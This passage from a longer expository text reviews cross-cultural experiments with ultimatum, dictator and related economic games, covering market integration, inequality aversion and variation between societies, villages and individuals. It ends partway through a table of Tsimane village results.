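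Income, wealth and schooling did not predict dictator offers once the analysis controlled for market integration. In the third-party game, wealthier players offered more, while those with higher incomes or larger households offered less. Average offers in that game were also usually lower than in the dictator game, even though the proposer risked punishment. The researchers couldn't explain either result.

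### Populations that played in both rounds

Henrich and colleagues count five populations that took part in both rounds: the Au, the Hadza, the Tsimane, the Orma and the Americans. Ensminger and Henrich count four, presumably because the Americans were graduate students in Los Angeles in the first round and adults from rural Missouri in the second.

In the first round, the Orma, who buy most of their food, made the highest ultimatum offers of the four small-scale societies, which fits the link between markets and higher offers. The Au are the main exception because they offered almost as much but buy practically none of their food.

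According to Henrich and colleagues, the earlier ultimatum results held up at four sites. The Orma contributed only dictator games to the 2010 analysis, so the four must be the other three small-scale societies and the United States. The Au are the clearest case, offering 43% on average in the first round and 44% in the second, despite a stricter procedure and a different stake. This is good evidence that their unusual behaviour wasn't caused by how Tracer first ran the game. Refusals are harder to compare, because responders in the first round generally answered a single actual offer, while those in the second stated in advance which offers they would accept.

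### World religion

The researchers had expected Christians and Muslims to offer more, on the theory that religions with moralising gods and regular shared rituals help large groups of strangers cooperate. They compared these players with everyone who followed a local religion or reported none. They found no reliable difference between Catholics and Protestants, or between Christians and Muslims.

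The effect disappeared when they added controls for continent. In ten of the 15 populations, at least 97% of players were Christian or Muslim, while none of the Hadza were. Most of the other non-adherents were Samburu, Shuar, Siberian or Colombian. Comparing adherents with non-adherents therefore largely means comparing a few populations with the rest, and the Hadza differ from churchgoers in Missouri in many ways besides religion. Henrich and colleagues call any conclusion about religion quite tentative.

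### Community size and refusals

People in larger communities set higher minimum acceptable offers. With the other variables at their averages, the researchers' model predicts that the most common minimum is zero in a community of 50 people and half the stake in a community of 5,000. Third parties from larger communities were also more willing to pay to punish a low offer.

Henrich and colleagues had predicted this from how reputation works. In a camp of 50, everyone soon hears who is stingy and can stop helping that person. In a town of several thousand, gossip doesn't reach everyone who might deal with the offender, so norms survive only if many people are willing to punish offenders even at a loss to themselves.

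The evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. The two populations with by far the largest communities, the Gusii and the Maragoli, are both Kenyan farming peoples, and the same fieldworker, Laban Gwako, ran the games with both. Anything else peculiar to them, or to those sessions, could look like an effect of community size. The effect remained after controlling for continent, but that doesn't separate the two groups from other Africans. Other populations don't fit the pattern well. The average minimum was much lower in Sanquianga, where communities have about 1,900 people, than among the Sursurunga, whose communities have fewer than 200, even without the four Sursurunga relatives who wanted all or nothing.

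When the researchers adjusted for community size, they found that ultimatum responders in more market-integrated places set slightly lower minimum acceptable offers. Without that adjustment, they found no significant relationship. If proposers in these places offered more only because responders there demanded more, the minimums should have risen along with the offers. The effect of market integration on offers also didn't change when the researchers controlled for each population's average minimum.

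Market integration predicted dictator offers, and more strongly than it predicted ultimatum offers. Different local conventions about what responders will accept can't explain this, because recipients in the dictator game can't reject an offer. Such conventions could still explain part of an ultimatum offer, but they can't be the only reason fairness differs between places.

### Why markets and fairness might go together

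Henrich and colleagues tested two explanations for why people in large societies are often fair to strangers they will never meet again. The first is that humans evolved in small bands where nearly everyone was a relative or a long-term partner, so their instincts mistakenly lead them to treat strangers in a modern city the same way. The second is that people had to develop new rules for dealing with strangers, and societies that did so grew at the expense of those that didn't.

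The second account starts from the risk in trade between strangers, where either side may cheat. If both expect fair dealing, they can spend less on precautions and complete more sales. Groups with such expectations become richer and larger, and their neighbours copy them, join them or are conquered by them. More trade then gives people more reason to learn the rules, and children who grow up with those rules come to feel that fair dealing is right in itself. On this account, markets and norms developed together, and neither simply caused the other.

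People in small communities tended to offer less to an anonymous partner, and to punish less, than people in towns. If instincts for dealing with kin were misfiring, they should have been at least as generous, since nearly everyone they meet is a relative or a neighbour. The finding therefore counts against the simple version of the first account. It is weaker evidence for the second, because many histories could have produced a correlation between markets and offers.

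The influence may run mostly from norms to markets. Traders may prefer to set up where people already deal fairly, and fair-minded people may move to where the traders are. The theory of joint development also predicts some of this, so the correlation can't show how much a new market would change a village's norms.

A second difficulty is that the analysis contains hundreds of offers but far fewer independent cases. The researchers measured market integration by community, with 30 communities in the dictator game, 26 in the ultimatum game and 16 in the third-party game. Four of the 15 populations live in Kenya. The market effect remained when the researchers allowed for similarities within each population and controlled for continent, but such corrections are rough with so few groups.

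Places with more trade also tend to have more schools, roads, clinics and officials. The researchers controlled for schooling and income, but they measured schooling for each person and market integration for each community. If growing up in a village with a school teaches everyone there to share with classmates, including those who leave school early, adjusting for each player's years of schooling wouldn't remove that influence. The estimated effect of market integration could then include it.

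Critics might also say that a player who sees cash and is told nothing about the other person may simply be following the rules of the marketplace, if they know any, without being fairer in general. Henrich and colleagues largely agree. They think cash and anonymity cue players to fall back on local rules for dealing with people outside lasting relationships, and they warn against treating students' behaviour in such games as human nature. On this reading, low offers in a place with few markets mean that people there have no strong rule about anonymous partners, though they may still share carefully with people they know.

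The remaining disagreement is over whether people in market societies have internalized the rule. Henrich and colleagues point out that these people follow it in the dictator game, where nobody can refuse their offer or punish them. But people who give out of habit, because the situation resembles a transaction, would do the same. Playing for food or tools instead of cash, with everything else unchanged, would help distinguish the two explanations.

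### Do markets change behaviour?

Later researchers have tried to avoid these problems. None of the studies below used the ultimatum game, so they test the broader claim that exposure to markets changes how people treat others, especially strangers.

Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, used folklore to address the shortage of societies. The anthropologist Yuri Berezkin had catalogued 2,564 motifs, such as a story, an image or a lesson, from oral traditions around the world. For 943 pre-industrial societies, Enke measured how many of 30 concepts related to trade or money occurred in their folklore, along with concepts related to helping, trust and emotions such as guilt. He also used an index to compare universal values, such as fairness and equality, with group values, such as family and obedience.

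Societies whose stories had more to do with trade also scored higher on all four moral measures. Societies one standard deviation higher on the market index scored 0.29 to 0.44 standard deviations higher on the moral measures. The pattern also held among neighbouring societies less than 100 kilometres apart. Folklore about education showed no such pattern and was negatively related to universal values. This makes it less likely that the market index simply reflects modernisation.

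To test whether markets affect morals, Enke used two factors that should have encouraged trade without depending on a people's values: closeness to ancient trade routes, and a varied landscape, which gives neighbours different goods to exchange. The differences in trade that these factors predicted were associated with differences in morals. When Enke compared societies only within the same modern country, the effect on trust shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The estimates for universal values, however, were three to four times as large as the simple correlations. Noise in the folklore data could explain this gap, but so could another influence that spread along the routes, such as Islam, whose spread economists had earlier studied using the same routes. Enke got similar results from landscape alone, which makes the second explanation less likely.

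A more basic limitation is that the method counts words without regard to what happens in the story. A tale about a merchant who ruins an honest farmer would count as both commercial and moral.

Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023), in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, compared people living in the same village in Greenland, where religion, government and schools are much the same for everyone. They ran a dice game with 543 people in 13 towns and settlements. An earlier version in Agneman (2020), *Essays on the Political Economy of Development*, describes the design in detail. Each participant rolled a die in private and reported the number, earning 10 Danish kroner (about $1.50) for a one and 60 for a six. The researchers could not tell whether any one person had lied, but honest reports should average 35 kroner across a group.

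The rest of the 60 kroner went to another participant. Some players were told nothing about this, some were told that the money would go to another participant in the study, and some that it would go to a person from their own village. On average, they reported 39.0, 38.7 and 35.1 kroner respectively. People evidently cheated a little when they didn't know who would lose money, and not at all when it was a fellow villager.

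Only people in the traditional economy drew this distinction. Those who got at least half their food from hunting, fishing, gathering or sharing reported 6.9 kroner less when a fellow villager stood to lose. Among people who fished, hunted or worked on boats for a living, the difference was 10.5 kroner. Participants who lived mainly on shop food, or had other kinds of jobs, reported honestly whoever stood to lose. People in the market economy thus seem to treat strangers as well as they treat neighbours, and there was no sign that market life made anyone less honest towards neighbours.

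Less honest people might still have chosen to become hunters. To address this, Agneman used the size of a person's birthplace and whether their parents came from small settlements, both of which influence a person's way of life before they can choose it. The estimates pointed in the same direction but were too imprecise to distinguish from zero (p = 0.26 using diet and 0.12 using occupation). The loser in the experiment was also either a fellow villager or someone unspecified, so the results may understate how differently people treat someone they know to be from elsewhere.

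The best evidence on the direction of influence comes from Ethiopia. In the late 1880s, Menelik, soon to be emperor, began a conquest that included the homeland of the Arsi Oromo, who had no towns. His army built camps on easily defended sites. Soldiers' families began trading there, and after Menelik's death in 1913 the camps turned into markets. Some Arsi settlements therefore ended up near a market and others far from one, for reasons that had nothing to do with how honest or commercial their people were.

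In the working paper *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules*, revised in 2025, Rustagi (2024) used this accident to study 720 people from 52 settlement groups. They live between one and five hours' walk from a weekly livestock market, and Rustagi compared members of the same clan who use the same market. The participants played a game in pairs. Each player had six birr and could put some into a common pot, which grew by half and was then split equally. A player therefore got back only 0.75 birr for each birr they put in, though the pair together gained. Players also stated what they would contribute for each amount the other might give. Rustagi scored how closely these answers tracked the partner's contribution. A score of one meant that a player always gave more when the partner did, and a score of zero typically meant that the player gave nothing.

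Players averaged 0.50 on this scale, and each additional 1.1 hours of walking lowered the score by 0.18. The same increase reduced the time people spent guarding the group's forest by about six hours a month, from an average of 28. It also shortened the group's annual ban on grazing there by almost a month, from an average of a month and a half.

Rustagi attributes this to the difficulty of judging an animal. A seller knows if a cow is ill or gives little milk, but the buyer learns this weeks later and is unlikely to find the seller again among thousands of people. People who live far from the market avoid the problem by selling to neighbours, whose reputations they know. Those who live close to it sell mostly to strangers and need a general rule against cheating. In discussions of an imaginary sale of sick cows, some of them laughed at the suggestion that the buyer might get his money back.

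Other markets in the area sell mainly goods whose quality is easy to check. People who lived near those markets also visited them more and were more prosperous, but they were no more cooperative. An extra hour's walk to one of these markets changed the cooperation score by 0.001, while an extra hour's walk to a livestock market lowered it by 0.16. If anything, groups farther from these other markets had somewhat longer grazing bans. The livestock markets also open on a second day each week to sell boots, butter, charcoal and similar goods, and visits on that day didn't predict cooperation either.

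If Rustagi is right, purchased calories may be a poor measure of what matters in a market. A household can buy all its rice and sugar without having to trust anyone, while a herder who grows his own barley may risk a month's income by trusting what a stranger tells him about a cow. The Ethiopian result also concerns willingness to return cooperation, which people may have without thinking that a windfall should be split equally.

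Markets don't always seem to improve behaviour. Rustagi cites a 2013 laboratory experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, who found that trading made people care less about harm to a third party. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later traced that effect to repeated play. An hour of trading in a laboratory is also a poor test of norms that may take generations to form.

A reform in Benin introduced formal property rights in randomly chosen villages. Ten years later, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) gave people there the chance to take money from an anonymous stranger in another village, with no one to stop them. They found that the reform had increased respect for strangers' property. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the other studies provide. But the reform changed property rights, not trade, so some of the apparent influence of markets in other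 studies may come from the legal institutions that tend to accompany markets.

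## Dictator and ultimatum offers compared

Because nobody can refuse a dictator offer, the extra amount people offer in the ultimatum game should measure their fear of refusal. If they offer 40% in the ultimatum game and 25% in the dictator game, that fear should account for the difference of 15 percentage points. This difference is fairly easy to interpret among students but harder to interpret in small-scale societies.

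### The original test

Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, asked whether a wish to be fair could alone explain ultimatum offers. If it could, people should offer the same in both games. Each student played one game, for either real or imaginary money. With real money, offers in the two games differed significantly, and doubling the sum had no effect. Cooper and Kagel (2013), in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, report that the most common offer was half in the ultimatum game and zero in the dictator game.

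Many proposers still gave money when recipients could not reject the offer. According to Bolton, Katok and Zwick's *Dictator game giving* (1998), 79% of proposers in the $10 dictator game gave something, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was $3. The zero that Cooper and Kagel mention presumably comes from the $5 version.

Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick had tested the fear of refusal differently in 1995. Their proposers divided $4 by choosing either an equal split or one that favoured themselves. In one version, responders who refused the unequal split lost their own share, but the proposer kept theirs. Over the last five of ten rounds, all of these games ended with the proposer choosing the unequal split and the responder accepting it, compared with 30% of ordinary ultimatum games. The figure for ordinary games rose to 46% when the experimenter could not see who had chosen what, so the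 threat of losing money seems to have mattered more than being watched.

### Smaller gaps in the field

In the first round of the cross-cultural project, fieldworkers ran the dictator game in three societies. Henrich and colleagues report average dictator offers of 31% among the Orma, 20% among the Hadza and 32% among the Tsimane. These were 70%, 60% and 86% of what people in the same societies offered in the ultimatum game. Hardly anyone gave nothing, although that is the most common choice among students.

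On this evidence, fear of refusal could explain 13 points of the Orma and Hadza ultimatum offers and five points of the Tsimane one. The Tsimane figure is a little odd, because responders there refused no offers and so gave proposers little reason to fear refusal.

In a much larger comparison from the second round, Barr and colleagues analysed both games in 15 societies, including students at Emory University in Atlanta. Everywhere except rural Missouri, the same proposers played both games, first the dictator game and then the ultimatum game with a new partner. Responders stated which offers they would accept before learning what they had received in the dictator game, so resentment of a stingy gift could not have affected their answers.

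These are the averages for eight of the groups:

| Group | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer | Gap in points | Minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emory students | 32% | 41% | +9 | 21% |
| Hadza | 26% | 26% | 0 | 25% |
| Tsimane | 26% | 27% | +1 | 7% |
| Gusii | 33% | 40% | +7 | 38% |
| Maragoli | 35% | 25% | −10 | 30% |
| Samburu | 40% | 35% | −5 | 6% |
| Sursurunga | 41% | 51% | +10 | 37% |
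| Sanquianga | 47% | 48% | +1 | 12% |

Across the whole sample, the average offer was 37% in the dictator game and 39% in the ultimatum game. The gap between the two games was three percentage points or less in eight of the 15 societies and between five and ten points in another five. The Maragoli and the Samburu offered less in the ultimatum game, where the other player could refuse.

The small gaps between ultimatum and dictator offers in most of these societies do not mean that proposers there had no reason to worry about refusals. The Hadza and the Tsimane had nearly the same gap but very different refusal rates. When Barr and colleagues matched every proposer's offer with every responder's answers in the same society, 35% of the Hadza pairings ended in a refusal, compared with 0.3% of the Tsimane pairings. Hadza proposers faced a real risk of refusal, but on average they offered no more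 in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

People who had given nothing or 10% in the dictator game raised their offers by 23 points on average in the ultimatum game, from about 6% to 29%. Those who had given at least 20% offered about the same in both games. The first group made only about one in seven of the offers in this analysis, so the overall average rose by just over two points.

Some of that rise may be a statistical artefact. If people's offers vary slightly between games, those who happened to be stingy in the first will tend to look more generous in the second. The same effect should lower the offers of people who were generous at first, but theirs fell by only about one point, which was not statistically significant. The 23-point rise is therefore probably mostly real, and suggests that fear of refusal strongly affects people who would otherwise keep nearly everything.

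### A formula for inequality aversion

Barr and colleagues wanted to know whether inequality aversion alone could explain both kinds of offer, and refusals as well. They expressed it in one formula:

utility = own payoff − α × variance of all players' payoffs

Utility is how much a person values an outcome. The variance is the average squared distance of the payoffs from their mean. The parameter α measures how strongly the person dislikes inequality, so someone with an α of zero cares only about money.

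Let the whole sum be 1 and the offer *x*. The proposer keeps 1 − *x*, the other player gets *x*, and the mean payoff is ½. Both payoffs are the same distance from the mean, so the variance is (½ − *x*)² and the proposer's utility is:

1 − *x* − α(½ − *x*)²

Giving away a little more costs the proposer money but makes the outcome more equal. As *x* rises, utility changes at the rate −1 + 2α(½ − *x*). The best dictator offer is the point where this rate is zero:

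dictator offer = ½ − 1/(2α)

If α is 1 or less, the proposer gives nothing. Squaring the distance allows for gifts between nothing and half. In an earlier model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, the penalty grew in direct proportion to the difference between payoffs, so proposers would give either nothing or exactly half. Many people, in both laboratories and villages, give amounts in between.

In the ultimatum game, a refusal leaves the players equal but with nothing, so its utility is zero. A responder should therefore accept any offer for which *x* − α(½ − *x*)² is at least zero. Solving for the smallest such offer gives:

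minimum acceptable offer = ½ − (√(1 + 2α) − 1)/(2α)

If both players have the same α and the proposer knows it, the proposer offers the amount they would have given anyway or the responder's minimum, whichever is larger.

If α is 1.2, the dictator offer is ½ − 1/2.4, or about 8%. A responder would refuse this in the ultimatum game because the penalty for inequality, 1.2 × 0.42² or about 0.21, exceeds the 0.08 on offer. The proposer therefore raises the offer to about 15%, the smallest the responder would accept.

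With an α of 2, the dictator offer is ½ − ¼, or 25%. The responder's minimum is 19%, so the proposer has no need to raise the offer and gives 25% in both games. The same calculation for other values shows how the gap appears and then disappears:

| α | Dictator offer | Minimum acceptable offer | Ultimatum offer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 9% | 9 |
| 1 | 0% | 13% | 13% | 13 |
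| 1.2 | 8% | 15% | 15% | 7 |
| 1.5 | 17% | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 19% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 40% | 27% | 40% | 0 |

The gap between ultimatum and dictator offers measures only how far the threat of refusal raises offers above what proposers would give freely. It can therefore be zero either because responders would accept low offers or because proposers are already generous. For example, responders with an α of 2 would refuse an offer of 15%, but proposers who already want to give more never make an offer that low.

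### Where the formula worked

The formula predicts the relationship between the two kinds of offer well. Ultimatum offers should equal dictator offers once dictator offers exceed about 17%, and every society's average dictator offer was above that level. When Barr and colleagues plotted one set of averages against the other, they found a line with a slope statistically indistinguishable from one and an intercept indistinguishable from zero. The ten-point drop among the Maragoli did not rule out the prediction for that society, partly because an average from 25 people is imprecise.

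The formula also fits the link, described earlier, between generous dictator offers and refusals of very large offers. It predicts that people start to refuse very large offers once their dictator offers exceed 37.5%. For example, people with an α of 5 would give 40% in the dictator game and refuse anything above 93% in the ultimatum game. The four societies least willing to accept large offers, the Sursurunga, the Au, Accra and Sanquianga, all had average dictator offers above 40%.

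The formula can also explain why offers were lower in the third-party punishment game than in the dictator game, a result that had puzzled the researchers. The bystander starts with half the sum, which is the mean payoff. Including the bystander therefore lowers the variance by a third for any given split, so an unequal offer feels less unequal. With an α of 5, the predicted offer falls from 40% to 35%. The actual averages across all societies were 37% and 32%.

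This explanation relies on a formula that gives every player's payoff the same weight, an assumption Barr and colleagues acknowledge is rather arbitrary. A proposer who ignored the bystander would have no reason to offer less.

### Where it failed

Barr and colleagues found no apparent relationship between a society's dictator offers and its minimum acceptable offers. The correlation calculated from the 15 published averages is about 0.05. If inequality aversion alone explained both, people in societies with more generous dictator offers should also have set higher minimum acceptable offers, because both would depend on α.

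The Gusii are the clearest exception. Their average dictator offer of 33% implies an α of about 2.9, and someone with that value should accept anything above 22%, but their average minimum acceptable offer was 38%. The Tsimane gave 26% in the dictator game, which implies a minimum of about 19%, but their average minimum was 7%. Barr and colleagues could statistically reject the prediction for only three societies, the Gusii, the Tsimane and Isanga village in Tanzania. But this is weak support for the formula, because small samples make it hard to reject even a poor prediction. In most of the other societies, the average minimum was also well below predicted.

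Barr and colleagues suggest that attitudes to vengeance also differ, and that most of these societies might disapprove of vengeful acts while the Gusii might approve. The Yasawa of Fiji are known to disapprove, but the researchers had no evidence about the other societies. This makes the explanation nearly circular, because the main sign that the Gusii favour vengeance is that they refuse low offers.

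There is better evidence from students that refusals involve more than a dislike of unequal outcomes. Cooper and Kagel describe a 1995 experiment in which Sally Blount told some responders that a computer had chosen their offer at random. These responders were willing to accept significantly lower offers than those who believed that the proposer had chosen. The same split is equally unequal in both cases, so some responders must also be reacting to what they think the proposer intended. A person's dictator offer is a poor guide to how strongly they would react this way.

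A local convention explains the Gusii results at least as well as a taste for vengeance does. The Gusii played more uniformly than any other group. Their most common offer was 30% in the dictator game and 40% in the ultimatum game, and most offers fell close to the average in both. Responders' minimums were also tightly clustered. We would expect roughly this pattern if everyone knew that responders would reject anything below 40%. Barr and colleagues did not ask Gusii players what they expected of one another, so this explanation is only a guess.

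The formula also predicts that nobody will offer more than half, but 10% of dictator offers and 7% of ultimatum offers exceeded that level. Among the Sursurunga, a third of ultimatum offers did. It predicts that nobody will refuse an even split, but 16% of Hadza responders did, as did the Sursurunga responders described earlier. Three of the five Hadza responders who refused half said they would accept nothing below 70% or 90%. The Hadza are known as hard bargainers, both over meat and with outsiders, and these three may have wanted to keep up that reputation. Although the game was anonymous, they were free to tell people afterwards what they had done.

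The formula also predicts no refusals in actual play, but 14% of all possible pairings ended in one. It would account for refusals if α varied within each society in a way that proposers couldn't see.

This would also help explain why people who gave little in the dictator game raised their offers so sharply in the ultimatum game. An ultimatum offer of about 15% would have been enough for responders just like themselves, but they offered 29% on average. They evidently expected other people to be more demanding than they were.

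Barr and colleagues conclude that differences in how much people value equality explain much of the variation between societies. The offers fit that conclusion, but they also fit a simpler account in which people learn a rule for sharing money with an anonymous partner and apply it in both games. Average offers would then be similar in the two games even if no one minded inequality for its own sake. Refusals might have distinguished between the two accounts, but the formula is least accurate at predicting the lowest offers people will accept.

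### The order of the games

The dictator game always came first, which may explain some of the similarity between offers. Someone who has just given away four coins may offer four again in the ultimatum game out of habit or to appear consistent, even if they are worried about a refusal.

The order of the games could also lower offers in the second one. Bolton and colleagues found that American students based their giving more on the total money available in the session than on the amount in each game. A proposer who thinks this way might feel entitled to keep more in the second game after giving generously in the first. This could explain why the Samburu offered five points less in the ultimatum game, where their responders accepted nearly every offer.

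The Emory students played the dictator game first, like everyone else, and still offered nine points more in the ultimatum game, so this order doesn't always remove the gap. In Missouri, different people played each game and the averages were 47% and 48%, so the small gap there can't come from people repeating an earlier choice. Both checks are rough, though. Only 15 Missourians made dictator offers, and a better test would run the games in both orders in the same village.

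### Mistaken beliefs about refusals

The gap between ultimatum and dictator offers reflects what proposers believe about responders, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. Among the Maragoli, the lowest offer responders would accept averaged 30%, but proposers offered only 25%, and 51% of all possible pairings ended in a refusal. Subtracting dictator offers from ultimatum offers can't measure fear of refusal when proposers with reason to fear it offer less in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

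Players who lowered their offers tended to be poorer than the others and to have given a lot in the dictator game. They may have been trying to make up for that generosity. If so, they misjudged the responders, since most players who lowered their offers earned nothing from the ultimatum game. The fieldworker also reported that the sessions were very long and that some people were angry by the time they played the ultimatum game. Barr and colleagues add that the Maragoli had recently been through a severe drought, and that AIDS had widowed almost 30% of the sample. They suggest that such shocks may have unsettled people's expectations of one another.

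Proposers' mistaken expectations can also change the gap between ultimatum and dictator offers, even when generosity and what responders will accept stay the same. A proposer who wrongly expects responders to refuse 30% will offer more than necessary, while one who wrongly expects them to accept 10% will offer too little. As in the first round, nobody systematically asked proposers what they expected. Asking how likely they thought refusal was at each offer would have shown whether they feared it.

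### The wording of the dictator game

Subtracting dictator offers from ultimatum offers also assumes that the dictator game measures how much people want to give. But students' gifts vary a good deal with the details of the game, including whether proposers may take money as well as give it.

Forsythe and colleagues told their players that the money was "provisionally allocated" to each pair. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues suspected that this wording made the money sound as if it belonged to both players. In their 1994 experiments, they described the proposer as a seller naming a price that the buyer had to pay. This change alone made no significant difference, but proposers gave less when they had also earned the seller's role in a quiz. They also gave less than in the original game when the experimenters could not find out who had given what. Two-thirds then gave nothing and fewer than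 6% gave half. In the $10 game that Forsythe and colleagues had run, about 21% gave nothing and about 20% gave half.

Hoffman and colleagues thought that proposers in the ordinary game worried about what others would think of them. Bolton and colleagues tested this with their own design and found no sign that hiding the choices from the experimenter reduced giving. They attribute the differences between studies to the written instructions, which may affect how much the situation seems to call for sharing.

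The gap between ultimatum and dictator offers depends on which dictator game a researcher uses as the baseline. The same ultimatum offers look motivated by fear of rejection when the baseline is low and by generosity when it is high. In the second round, translators checked each version of the shared script by translating it back into English, which at least kept the wording consistent across societies.

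### Rich countries or students?

A larger collection of experiments suggests that the gap is wider in rich countries, though differences in who takes part may explain this. Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues (2021), in *Social preferences across different populations*, combined 96 average offers from ultimatum games with 144 from dictator games. They excluded studies in which people had already played another game, so the order of play can't explain their result.

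In the working version of the analysis, the predicted gap between ultimatum and dictator offers was about six percentage points in the least developed countries and nearly 18 in the most developed. The gap was wider in the most developed countries mainly because predicted dictator offers fell from 36% to 21%, while ultimatum offers fell only from 42% to 38%. The six-point gap was not statistically significant, but this does not show that there was no gap.

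This seems to contradict the second round of the project, in which people gave more in the dictator game where they bought more of their food. But the rich-country experiments mostly took place in laboratories, and all but one of the laboratory studies used students. Experiments in poorer countries were more often done in the field. When the researchers allowed for this difference, the predictions changed considerably:

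| Setting | Gap in the least developed countries | Gap in the most developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Field | 5 points | 8 points |
| Laboratory | 14 points | 18 points |

The predicted gap is almost ten points wider in the laboratory than in the field, but fewer than four points wider in the richest countries than in the poorest. The remaining effect of development was no longer statistically significant on two of the three measures. However, few laboratory studies were done in poor countries, so the analysis can't separate the two influences very well.

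The researchers interpret a wider gap as a sign that people are less fair because they assume that ultimatum offers show what responders in a country regard as the norm. The second-round data cast doubt on that assumption. Across the 15 societies, the average ultimatum offer was 39%, but the average minimum acceptable offer was only 18%, so most proposers offered more than the least that responders would take.

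The two American groups in the second round also suggest that the difference has more to do with being a student than with wealth. Emory students gave 32% in the dictator game and 41% in the ultimatum game. Adults in rural Missouri, who live in the same rich country and buy all their food, gave almost half in both.

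## Differences within societies, between villages and between individuals

Gaps as large as the one between the Atlanta students and the rural Missourians also occur between villages in the same society and between neighbours in the same village. These gaps complicate any explanation based on norms, which members of a group are supposed to share.

### How the variation divides up

Statisticians can divide the variance in people's offers into a part between groups and a part within them. In the first round of the cross-cultural project, Henrich and colleagues found that differences between groups made up about 12% of the variance in individual ultimatum offers. The other 88% lay among members of the same group. For the second round, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012), in *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour*, separated societies from the villages or camps within them. The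 last column here is what remains:

| Decision | Between societies | Between communities in one society | Within communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator offer | 10.5% | 4.5% | 85.0% |
| Ultimatum offer | 23.5% | 3.0% | 73.5% |
| Responder's minimum acceptable offer | 29.5% | 1.8% | 68.7% |
| Offer in the third-party punishment game | 10.0% | 4.3% | 85.7% |
| Lowest offer that bystanders would not punish | 37.9% | 2.8% | 59.3% |

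A person's society matters about twice as much for ultimatum offers as for dictator offers, and even more for what responders and bystanders will tolerate. Local conventions about what responders will accept would produce this pattern, because such conventions don't affect dictator offers.

The 10.5% for dictator offers may seem to conflict with the finding that market integration accounts for about half of the differences between societies' average offers. An invented example shows how both can be true:

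| Village | Market nearby? | Half the villagers offer | The other half offer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| B | no | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| C | yes | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| D | yes | 30% | 70% | 50% |

The overall average is 40%. Villages A and D each differ from it by ten points and the other two match it, so the variance of the village averages is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50. Someone who knew only which villages had a market would guess 35% for A and B and 45% for C and D. Each guess would be off by five points, leaving a variance of 25. Having a market therefore accounts for half of the variance between villages.

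Every villager is 20 points from their own village's average, which adds 400 to the variance. Differences between villages account for 50 of the total of 450, or 11%, and the market accounts for 25 of that 50, or less than 6% of the total. Knowing about the market therefore helps a good deal in predicting a village's average but hardly at all in predicting what one villager will do.

### The dispute over the Pahari Korwa

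A researcher who visits one village in each society can't tell whether differences between the societies come from culture or from something else about those villages, such as their size or how many residents are related. The anthropologists Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace raised this objection in 2011. They held culture constant by comparing villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India. Villagers played a public goods game for money, in which players decide how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone, and a second game with salt.

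Differences between villages accounted for about 4% of the variance in money contributions, which Lamba and Mace considered comparable to the 12% between societies in the first round. Age and the number of guests a person invited to a festival predicted contributions of money, while village size and the person's number of adult sisters predicted decisions about salt. Lamba and Mace concluded that demography and ecology cause at least some of the variation that others attribute to culture.

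In the cross-cultural team's 2012 reply, Henrich and colleagues dispute nearly all of this. They say the project did not mostly sample single communities, because eight of the 15 first-round sites included more than one. Their table shows only seven, which would make Lamba and Mace's claim of mostly single-community sampling just about right for the first round. In the second round, 11 of 16 sites included several communities, and differences between communities in the same society were small.

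They also object to comparing different games. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, villages accounted for 27% of the variance in a public goods game but only 13% in the ultimatum game. If the same ratio held in India, the 4% would shrink to about 2%, a sixth of the figure for societies. But that ratio comes from five villages of one people, and the Tsimane data only partly support the team's case. The 13% of variance between villages in Tsimane ultimatum offers was as large as the share between all the societies in the first round. This comparison is rough because the two percentages refer to different totals, but it suggests that villages can matter.

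The theoretical part of the reply is more persuasive. The team argues that people learn rules for particular situations, and that these rules influence them alongside self-interest, kinship and many other things. If a game doesn't remind the Pahari Korwa of any local rule, the other influences will have more effect and villages will differ. Norms may also adapt to local conditions, so a link between behaviour and environment doesn't rule out culture. The team adds that Lamba and Mace tried dozens of variables, and that the ones that predicted play with money didn't predict play with salt.

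This account is hard to test unless researchers specify beforehand which games should bring a rule to mind. Otherwise, they can take uniform play as evidence of a norm and scattered play as evidence that the game didn't evoke one.

*The evolution of fairness* (Lamba and Mace, 2013) reports on the ultimatum game itself, which avoids the problem of comparing different games. The stake was 100 rupees, about two days' pay, according to The Dish's *What's Fair Is Fair* (2014). The most common offer across all the villages was half, but people in some villages offered around 30% and in others as much as 70%. Responders rejected only five offers, although some offers were as low as 5%.

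These results are strong evidence against a single Pahari Korwa rule for dividing money with an anonymous partner. Each village might instead have its own convention, or there might be no convention anywhere, with village averages differing partly by chance because the villages are small. Refusals were rare, which makes the second possibility more plausible, since a proposer who departed from local custom would almost never have lost money by doing so.

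Sampling several villages of each kind would separate these influences better, because the peculiarities of a single village are then less likely to pass for an effect of social organisation. A later project, *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations*, did this in 36 villages, which the researchers grouped by how commonly women leave home when they marry. The 720 participants played the dictator game and two other games.

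### Nine Tsimane villages

The most thorough study of villages within one society is by Gurven, Zanolini and Schniter (2008), in *Culture sometimes matters*. They ran dictator games in nine Tsimane villages, all within several hours' travel of the same market town. In each village, 20 to 25 proposers divided 20 bolivianos, a little less than a day's pay. Players in the receiving role guessed the most common offer and earned a bonus if they were right. An interviewer also asked what the morally correct offer would be. These are the averages for six of the villages:

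| Village | Actual offer | Guess at the most common offer | Offer that people called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem | 28% | 33% | 32% |
| Campo Bello | 36% | 23% | 43% |
| San Miguel | 43% | 32% | 32% |
| Cedral | 47% | 38% | 46% |
| La Cruz | 50% | 32% | 33% |
| Chacal | 51% | 38% | 63% |

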